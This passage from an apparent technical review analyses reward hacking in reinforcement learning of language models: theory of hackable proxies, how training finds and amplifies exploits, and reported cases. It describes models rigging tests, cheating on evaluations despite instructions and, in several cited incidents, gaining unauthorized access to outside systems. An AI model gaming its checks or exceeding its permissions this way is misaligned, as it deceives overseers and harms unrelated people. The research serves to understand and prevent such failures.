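Here K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 8.7. Allowing a larger KL divergence than this cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the policy any further.

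Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, without training a policy. Their strictest best-of-n test, with 8,192 responses, reached a KL divergence of only about 8, whereas reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further. Their results support the view that more data delays overoptimization only slowly, but the experiments don't test the long decline in Gao and colleagues' curve. None of these experiments cover training on right-or-wrong checks, which has no learned reward model to exploit.

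### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Gao and colleagues' proxies were useful up to a point. A designer might hope for a proxy that stays safe however far training goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such proxies hardly exist. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

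J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

The theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some randomness. If every such policy is available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every situation can occur. The theorem also holds for smaller sets of policies, as long as the set contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

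The argument is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two plans. Suppose that two reward functions form an unhackable pair and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy scores the same as a 40% chance of the best policy and a 60% chance of the worst under the first reward function, but the same as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst under the second. An even coin toss between best and worst then scores higher than the third policy under the first reward function and lower under the second, which makes the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

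Whether a proxy reward is hackable can depend on whether the system can act randomly. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only follow fixed plans, because a plan that scores higher on this proxy than another always cleans at least as many rooms.

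Once the robot can act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. Language models also act at random, since they sample their responses.

The theorem proves only that a harmful improvement exists. Training might never reach it, or it might reduce true reward very little. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimization. In the example curve above, a developer who stops at a KL divergence of 55 keeps all of the gain.

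### Exploits in production models

Evidence from commercial models is less clear because their developers have no gold score to compare with the proxy. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview because of two behaviors, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before the model learned these behaviors, and changed the training tasks to prevent them from recurring.

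Of the two behaviors, the caveats are closer to an extreme solution. Honest answers often need caveats, which makes them a sign of honesty, but the model added far more than were useful. Still, Anthropic does not report how many caveats the model wrote or how much reward they earned, so it is hard to judge how extreme the result was. The notes look more like a misplaced habit, since Anthropic traces them to other training tasks whose instructions did mention a reviewer.

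In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. The figure therefore covers ordinary bugs as well as exploitable rewards.

METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were cheating on its evaluations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's rates for one task under different instructions. With the original instructions, 80% of attempts involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70%. The rate was also 70% when the instructions asked for no shortcuts and explained that the work would help Alzheimer's research. The rate was 95% when the instructions asked the model to use only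 methods that the task's designer likely intended.

These rates show how little the wording helped, but they don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users did not want this behavior and did it anyway, which rules out simple misunderstanding as the explanation.

Cheating on a pass-or-fail test is an ordinary shortcut, since it scores no higher than a working program would. Cheating is closer to an extreme solution when the score is finely graded, as with running time, because tampering with the timer can beat any honest solution.

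Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a test of programming ability. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another programming test and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

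The evidence is mixed on whether cheating increases with ability, as Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of tests designed to catch cheating, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, another such benchmark, more capable models did less reward hacking.

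### Extreme scores and extreme effects

A policy can earn an extreme score without affecting the world much. OpenAI, for example, called the boat's behavior harmless and amusing in a video game. The stopped cars existed only in a simulator, although the same policy on a real road would strand people. Gao and colleagues' models produced poor text, and the excess caveats would mostly have wasted readers' time. METR's findings concern cheating on tests. In none of these cases did the damage spread far beyond the task, as it does in the flooded workshop.

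Some incidents in the summer of 2026 affected the outside world. According to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks in July on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other targets, apparently to cheat on tests. Anthropic reported that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

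These cases had extreme effects but not extreme scores, since a model could gain at most a solved test by attacking, which it could in principle also achieve honestly. The effects fell on people who had nothing to do with the task, though they were still limited compared with those in the classical thought experiments.

It is unclear how much training contributed to these incidents. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months while training continued, which could have reinforced the behavior. Anthropic suspects that training tasks that models could cheat on contributed to its own incidents, and a model it deliberately trained on such tasks behaved worse in simulations. But Anthropic also blames the test setup, because the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

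In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest that most known exploits have been harmless because extreme effects require great competence as well as a flawed objective. They study objectives that score only outcomes. A robot with an untrained network will probably just fall over, whatever its objective, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world to satisfy it.

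Under the conditions of their theorem, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much like stopping at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve. The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. Gradient training is not guaranteed to produce such an agent, so the theorem describes a danger at the limit of capability and does not predict what any particular training run will do.

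## Can training find an exploit that the model never tries?

Gradient training uses only the policy's own rollouts, so it can't reinforce an exploit, even a perfect one, until the policy happens to try it. The ideal maximizer in the classical argument, by contrast, considers every option, including ones that nobody has tried.

### How rare is too rare?

A language model almost never gives a text a probability of exactly zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?*, the softmax function leaves some tiny probability for every word, and therefore for every text that the rules of generation permit. What matters in practice is whether a text turns up in the number of rollouts that a training run can afford. If a behavior has probability s in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent rollouts is

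1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For an exploit that the policy tries once in a million rollouts, this gives:

| Rollouts | Chance that the exploit appears |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 460,800 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

The figure of 460,800 attempts comes from a real experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which ran for 450 updates with 128 prompts per update and eight attempts per prompt.

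Only rollouts on tasks that contain the flaw count toward n. If the model can rewrite the tests in one task out of a hundred, only 10,000 of a million rollouts could discover the exploit, and the probability of discovering it drops from 63% to 1%. The formula also treats s as fixed, but s changes with every training update.

The probability of behavior that the policy doesn't sample still shifts a little, because probabilities must add up to 1. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out this effect in *BroRL* for the choice of a single word. The update lowers the scores of all unsampled words if the sampled words earned positive reward on balance, and raises them if the reward was negative. The size of the change depends on how likely the unsampled word already was, not on the reward it would have earned. An untried exploit therefore gets the same change as an equally likely untried output that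 would earn no reward.

Even when the model tries an exploit, training reinforces it only if it gets more reward than the other attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trains a model on small games in which it has to leave a room. The games in the pretraining data allow 20 steps, but the reinforcement learning runs allow only four to seven, because with 20 every attempt would win and the model would have nothing to learn from. Similarly, rigging a test gives no advantage on a programming task that every other attempt passes honestly, and it gives the largest advantage on tasks that the model cannot yet do.

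### The case that training only sharpens

Researchers have studied the same limit by asking whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, training can find only the exploits that the model already produces occasionally. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and the trained model many attempts at each problem, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

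Yue and colleagues ran this test on models of up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. In the run of 450 updates, results on the training problems moved in opposite directions:

| Updates | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
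|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME24. A version of it from a different training run solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest correct answers on a set of grade-school problems. For 24 of the 25 questions that the model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, at least one solution used sound reasoning.

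Yue and colleagues suggest that training updates keep favoring what a language model already tends to write because the space of possible texts is so large. Almost any text that departs from the patterns learned in pretraining is nonsense and earns no reward. Programs that learn Atari games or Go from scratch do discover new strategies, but they choose among far fewer actions.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) could trace those habits to their source because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of known data. These included up to three collections of worked mathematics problems, each in a recognizable format. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems made the models settle on one of these formats, usually within the first pass over the training questions.

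Training did not always settle on the most common or the most accurate format. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and training moved almost all of its answers to the second, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, a new model started from a similar split but settled on the first format and ended up less accurate. Since training can fail to settle on a better method that the model already uses regularly, it can presumably fail to settle on a good exploit too.

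### The case that training adds

ProRL, a 2025 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, challenged the view that training only sharpens abilities the base model already has. It argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce a model that solves problems the base model fails on even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a related NVIDIA report, describes such a run. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 tasks, ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles, for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight stages.

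Long training runs tend to stall because the policy's outputs become too alike. To prevent this, the team sampled with more randomness than usual, let unlikely words gain probability faster, and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. The reported gains were 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the base model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets even on easy tasks. The team didn't give the base model many attempts, so the results cannot show that any of the solved problems were out of its reach before training.

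Wu and colleagues, a team that includes several of ProRL's authors, made that comparison on the released models, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved another 2,388. In one graph-coloring puzzle, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested.

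Some of the limit comes from how developers set up training. In the *BroRL* experiments, Hu and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512 for a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates. The model began to improve again, whereas more training with 16 rollouts made it worse. A behavior with a probability of one in a thousand per rollout has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 rollouts and a 40% chance among 512.

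### New behavior from familiar steps

The clearest evidence that training can build something new comes from a toy language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), a small model learned rules that replace one string of symbols with another, such as "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce long strings to a single target symbol. On the harder puzzles, the length limit left no room to apply the rules one at a time. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, but not on whether the intermediate steps were valid.

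The model could therefore succeed by merging several valid steps into one, or by using an exploit: writing a false step that happened to lead to the right symbol. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts, mostly by merging steps. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered ordinary steps by about round 12,500.

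Group-based training strengthens a feature if it is more common in the successful attempts at a prompt than in the failed ones. False steps often led to failure, so they stayed rare. They remained common under a comparison method that imitated every successful attempt, including any false steps it contained. Group-based training protects only against unreliable exploits, because it would have strengthened a false step as much as a valid one if the false step always reached the right symbol.

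Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how sharpening can look like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the overall success rate to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

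The same arithmetic applies to exploits that take several steps. Suppose an exploit requires five actions, such as finding the test files and working out how they run, and the policy takes each action 1% of the time. The sequence then has a probability of one in ten billion, and a run of 460,800 rollouts would almost certainly miss it. If ordinary training raises the probability of each action to 10%, the sequence's probability becomes one in 100,000, and the same run has a 99% chance of finding it. Many of these actions are also useful in honest programming, so training can make an exploit likely to be found before it has ever rewarded one.

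Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%. Given these results, both camps accept that training can amplify behavior that the base model shows once in a thousand attempts, but they still disagree about much rarer behavior. The evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Commercial runs are presumably much larger, which should make rare discoveries more likely.

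### What widens the search

Partial rewards can lead a policy to behavior it would never have sampled at the start. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 20, and the grader scores longer ones slightly higher. If the lengths follow a bell curve, an answer of 400 words appears less than once in 10²³ attempts. But the policy does produce answers of 220 words, and training reinforces them, which raises the average. After ten increases of 20 words, the average answer is 400 words long, and no rollout had to be much longer than the average at the time.

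Experiments confirm that rewarding partial progress can help training start. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model produced a target output only about 0.5% of the time. All-or-nothing rewards failed to teach it, but rewards for partial progress raised its success rate to nearly 50%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks that the base model never solved. Rewarding each passed test helped the model start learning but soon stopped helping. Training then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and after a period of exploration the model suddenly found the key strategy.

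Partial credit does not always extend what a model can eventually do. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that partial credit sped up early learning, but that models trained on all-or-nothing rewards eventually solved slightly more problems when given many attempts. Partial credit matters most when the model would otherwise earn no reward.

Developers also reward novelty directly. *ExTra* compares each successful answer with earlier answers to the same prompt and adds a bonus that grows with the difference:

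bonus = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier answer)

Failed answers get no bonus. When every attempt at a prompt fails, the method takes a partial attempt that the model wrote with little uncertainty and has the model continue from there. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds from the start but one in 50 succeeds from the chosen point, the model needs 50 attempts on average to succeed instead of 1,000.

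On six mathematics benchmarks, a small model trained with the full method averaged 52.0% accuracy, compared with 47.1% with ordinary GRPO. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Most of the improvement came from the novelty bonus. Restarts alone raised accuracy by 0.9 points and slightly reduced the share solved within 16 attempts.

The *ExTra* bonus would go to any answer that the grader accepts, including a rigged test, and would be larger if the rigged test looked unlike the honest solutions. The bonus can therefore favor a rigged test over an honest solution that earns the same pass-or-fail reward, although the *ExTra* experiments were not about exploits.

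Generalization also widens the search, because training on one behavior changes the probability of similar ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logical circuits. Training required the model to learn two kinds of shortcut. In tests, the model also used a third kind correctly on seven of nine circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required it. An exploit that resembles rewarded behavior may similarly become common enough to sample before it receives any reward itself.

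### Exploits that models have read about

A pretrained model can learn about many exploits from what people have written, without having to find them by accident. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on such text changes a model's behavior. They used a language model to write two sets of documents. One set described a fictional Claude that always exploits its rewards when it can, and the other a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of a model doing it.

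The team continued pretraining several models on documents that described either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% after those about an honest one. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell to 2.9%, respectively. One of the other models did not hack more after training on the documents about a cheating Claude. Many of the hacks were mild, such as exaggerating a phone's strengths in a review.

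A more serious test gave Haiku programming problems along with the grading code, whose comments pointed out a flaw. After brief training on answer format alone, the ordinary model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.02% of rollouts, and the model trained on text about a cheating Claude did so in 0.09%. At those rates, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 rollouts is 18% for the ordinary model and 59% for the other. In a run of 460,800 rollouts on such problems, even the ordinary model would make about 92 attempts. Knowledge about cheating therefore matters most for exploits that are too rare for a run to find without it.

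More realistic training afterwards brought test overwriting back to about zero, which suggests that ordinary safety training can suppress this kind of knowledge, but a small follow-up experiment suggests that such training may not erase it. Hu and colleagues took models that rarely reasoned about reward after the later training, and trained them further with a grader that accepted exploits as well as intended solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. These documents were far more concentrated than anything in normal pretraining data, so the experiment shows that training on them can have this effect but doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Anthropic researchers later used similar documents to teach models about exploits in a study of emergent misalignment.

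### Which edges stay out of reach

Limited exploration protects best against exploits that earn no reward until they are complete. For example, the cauldron agent got around its 50-kilogram limit by building helpers. A policy that had never built anything would need a long chain of unlikely actions to do this, with no reward for completing half of it. An ideal planner would find this solution, but gradient training from sampled rollouts probably would not.

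In the simplest version of the cauldron story, though, the score rises with every bucket. A policy that sometimes pours a fifth bucket scores higher than one that stops at four, so training can move toward the flood one bucket at a time. Training could move OpenAI's boat toward its lagoon in similar small steps, because the boat earned points for every target it hit.

Whether training finds an isolated exploit depends on what the policy already tends to try, and training can make the policy more or less likely to try it. As the policy settles on a few successful methods, it samples fewer alternatives, and an exploit that it missed early on may become even rarer. But developers counteract this narrowing because they want models to find better solutions to hard problems. They use more rollouts, novelty bonuses and partial credit, which also help the policy find exploits that the grader cannot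 tell from real solutions.

Prior knowledge can remove the need to find an exploit by chance. A policy that started from random actions would have almost no chance of building the encryption device that Yudkowsky described in reply to Schmidhuber, but a language model trained on that reply could suggest it on its first attempt.

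## How fast does training amplify an exploit once it has been sampled?

An exploit that appears in one rollout in a thousand hardly affects a model's behavior, but it becomes a problem if training makes it common. How quickly that happens depends on how much reward the exploit gets and how often the policy already uses it. The update rule also makes a large difference.

### Two growth equations

Suppose that a policy can do a task in only two ways. The honest solution earns a reward of R, and the exploit earns R + D. The policy uses the exploit with probability p, and a single parameter, the logit z, sets that probability:

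p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of −4.6 gives 1%. The average reward is R + Dp. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of the average reward is D p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves z at this rate, and p moves at p(1 − p) times the rate of z:

dp/dt = D p²(1 − p)²

One unit of time is 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate. Starting from p₀, the exploit reaches 50% after a time of

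T = (1/D) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

With D = 1, this takes about 108 units from a starting rate of 1% and about 1,013 units from 0.1%. The first term dominates when the exploit is rare, so an exploit ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long. The exploit looks negligible for most of this time. Starting from 1%, its rate is only about 2% halfway through and 12% after nine-tenths of the time.

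Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary theory, gives much faster growth. It describes a population in which each type multiplies according to how much fitter it is than the average. With reward in place of fitness, it becomes

dp/dt = D p(1 − p)

An exploit that starts at probability p₀ now reaches 50% after a time of (1/D) × ln((1 − p₀)/p₀), which is 4.6/D if it starts at 1% and 6.9/D if it starts at 0.1%. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) links this equation to natural policy gradient.

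The two equations differ by a factor of p(1 − p), which is close to p for a rare exploit. Under plain gradient ascent, rarity slows an exploit's growth in two ways. First, the policy seldom tries the exploit, so training seldom raises its logit. Second, a rise in the logit adds little to a small probability. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 1% to 2.7%, but raises 27% to 50%. Replicator dynamics has only the second effect, because the logit rises at the constant rate D however seldom the policy tries the exploit.

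*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the extra factor of p to the policy generating its own training data. The factor disappears in supervised learning, where the data show the right action every time. Trained directly on examples of the exploit, the two-way policy would go from 1% to 50% in about 5.6 units, and from 0.1% to 50% in about 7.9.

Training amplifies a rare exploit slowly because the exploit is seldom sampled, not because the updates are weak. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the logit of a sampled action moves in proportion to one minus its probability, so a rare exploit gets nearly the largest possible update each time it is sampled. A replicator-style method compensates for the rarity by giving rare samples more weight, so that each sample of an exploit with a 1% probability counts 100 times. *Interpolating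 Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) notes that this correction cancels out in the plain softmax update. It remains in the replicator update, which is therefore noisier.

### One success in eight

Group-relative training, the method behind GRPO, falls between the two. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task eight times. Seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth rigs the test and earns the only reward. The exploit then has an advantage of about 2.65, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38.

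Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage of a rare success large, and it also cancels D. If the exploit earned 0.1 more than the honest attempts instead of 1 more, its lead over the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, so its advantage would still be 2.65. An exploit with a small reward lead therefore grows as fast as one with a large lead, as long as nothing else makes the rewards in the group differ.

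But a group without the exploit contributes nothing, and when the exploit's rate is 1%, about 92% of groups of eight don't contain it. Larger groups miss it less often. In the limit of very large groups, the growth equation becomes

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The table compares the rules at D = 1 and the same learning rate. It leaves out clipping and KL penalties, which slow the growth.

| Update rule | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 0.1% to 50% |
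|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 108 | 1,013 |
| Group-relative, groups of eight | 44 | 387 |
| Group-relative, very large groups | 20 | 63 |
| Replicator dynamics | 4.6 | 6.9 |

### Measured curves

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) includes measurements that can test these equations. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, a different one in each run. The last three columns of the table below show each equation's predictions, scaled to match the 11 steps measured for "forgotten".

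| Word | Starting rate | Measured steps to 50% | Plain gradient | Group-relative, large groups | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 421 | 87 | 29 |

Plain gradient ascent predicts far too long a wait for rare words. Replicator dynamics predicts the wait for "midnight" correctly but predicts too short a wait for anything rarer. The group-relative equation comes closest overall, though five runs are too few to show which rule they followed. The starting rates are also rough. Each matches a whole number divided by 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once when Prime Intellect measured its rate.

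Prime Intellect attributes the longer waits for words with starting rates below 1% to an early search phase. Each training step used 128 rollouts, so at its starting rate "Tuesday" would have appeared in only about one step in five. Once such a word began to spread, its use increased rapidly, in the same way as for the common words.

In a second set of experiments, the model wrote short texts that had to meet a list of requirements, and the word "silver" earned a hidden bonus. In the standard version, half of the rollouts contained the word at step 58. Prime Intellect found that the rise from near zero to half typically took about 20 steps, so the growth would have become visible at around step 40. The hidden reward varied most between rollouts within two steps of the halfway point, when 34% to 58% of them contained the word. This matches the equations, in which p(1 − p) is largest at 50%.

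A single word is much easier to produce than a working exploit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied real exploits in 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program, and a loophole allowed the model to write that function itself. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Hacks include correct programs that come with a rigged test function, so the onset does not mean that half of the programs are wrong.

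In these runs, the rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach 50% than models that hacked less. With the same starting model, the onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem. It came earlier with more rollouts, as one would expect if training can't amplify a rare exploit until it has been sampled.

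Onset also varied by chance. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict that of five more runs with identical settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average. They did better with a simulator that tracks how often the model solves, hacks or fails each problem, and how success on one problem changes behavior on the others. Using data from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%.

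The two-way model leaves out how an exploit spreads from one problem to another, and without that spread amplification may barely begin. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes experiments with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Models from the Qwen family, which Deng and colleagues also used, learned to hack very slowly unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to apply hacking learned on one problem to others. In the run_tests() experiments, the same exploit worked on every problem, so a model needed to generalize less.

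### How chance can pick the winner

The equations describe average growth, but individual runs can turn out differently depending on which actions they sample early. Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient can settle permanently on a worse action, and they explain this danger with a quantity they call the committal rate. If the policy happens to pick the same action at every update, the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. The committal rate is the largest power α for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α after t updates.

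A method can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate because the other actions become exponentially less likely.

Two numerical examples show why the limit is 1. If the chance of trying something else after t picks of the same action is 1/(t + 1), the chance of trying nothing else in the n updates after the first pick is 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero as n grows, so the policy eventually tries an alternative. If the chance is instead 1/2 after the first pick and halves with each further pick, the policy has about a 29% chance of never trying anything else, however long training lasts.

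This kind of lock-in can shut out an exploit as easily as an honest solution. Mei and colleagues use it to explain why the results of practical algorithms vary so much with the random seed. They show that developers can get around it by running a fast method several times in parallel and keeping the best run. If the exploit has the highest reward, however, this remedy makes the exploit more likely to be selected. Suppose each run has a one-in-five chance of learning the exploit and otherwise ends up honest. Keeping the highest-scoring of five runs then selects an exploiting run 67% of the time.

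### How the starting policy picks the winner

When several solutions earn reward, their starting probabilities affect which one takes over. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one solution gains on another whenever its probability times its advantage is larger. This is why a common second-best action delayed the best one in the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1.

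Geodesic, which studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, explored this in a 2026 toy model. A faithful solution earns 0.8 on average, because the policy can complete 80% of the tasks properly. A hack always works and earns 1, and anything else earns nothing. The hack won when the two started out equally likely, but the policy learned the faithful solution first when the hack started out much rarer.

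But the faithful solution's lead does not last. Once nearly all attempts are faithful, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the faithful solution has almost no advantage, while the hack still has an advantage of 0.2. With D = 0.2, plain gradient ascent takes about 541 units to raise a hack from 1% to 50%, five times as long as with D = 1.

A good starting policy can only delay the hack, because exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy in models of this kind. The delay may outlast the training run, but sampling makes it less dependable. In some of Geodesic's sampled runs, the hack was sampled early and the policy then learned it, even from starting points where the exact gradient led to the faithful solution.

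If two solutions earn exactly the same reward, the one that starts out more likely stays more likely. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing. The proof tracks v = e^(−logit) for each solution. The difference between the two v's stays constant while both shrink, so the ratio between them grows, and with it the ratio between the probabilities.

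Suppose that an honest solution initially accounts for 2% of attempts and an equally rewarded exploit for 1%, while the other 97% fail. The v's can start at 50 and 100. By the time they have fallen to 1 and 51, the honest solution accounts for about 97% of attempts, the exploit for 2% and failures for 1%. The ratio of honest solutions to exploits has gone from 2:1 to 51:1. Under replicator dynamics it would have stayed at 2:1, which would leave the exploit with a third of all successful attempts. The same feedback can affect behavior that the reward ignores.

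In practice, the strategy that is more common at the start does not always come to dominate. Deng and colleagues also ran tasks in which the model could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, many of the programs that passed were ordinary wrong solutions, and programs that plainly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. But hard-coding eventually dominated, presumably because it passes the examples every time, whereas a wrong solution passes them by luck.

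### When the honest solution wins

D varies by task and falls as the model gets better. If honest attempts pass with probability q and the exploit always passes, then D = 1 − q. D is 0.95 on a task that the model solves honestly 5% of the time and 0.05 on one that it solves honestly 95% of the time. Under plain gradient ascent, the exploit takes 19 times as long to spread on the second task. Honest solutions can therefore stay more common than the exploit if the model gets better at them before the exploit becomes common.

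Group-relative training changes this somewhat, because it compares attempts only with others at the same problem. Suppose that of eight attempts, five pass legitimately, one passes by an exploit and two fail. All six that pass have an advantage of 0.58, so training reinforces the exploit as much as each legitimate success, but much less than if the exploit were the only success, which would give it an advantage of 2.65.

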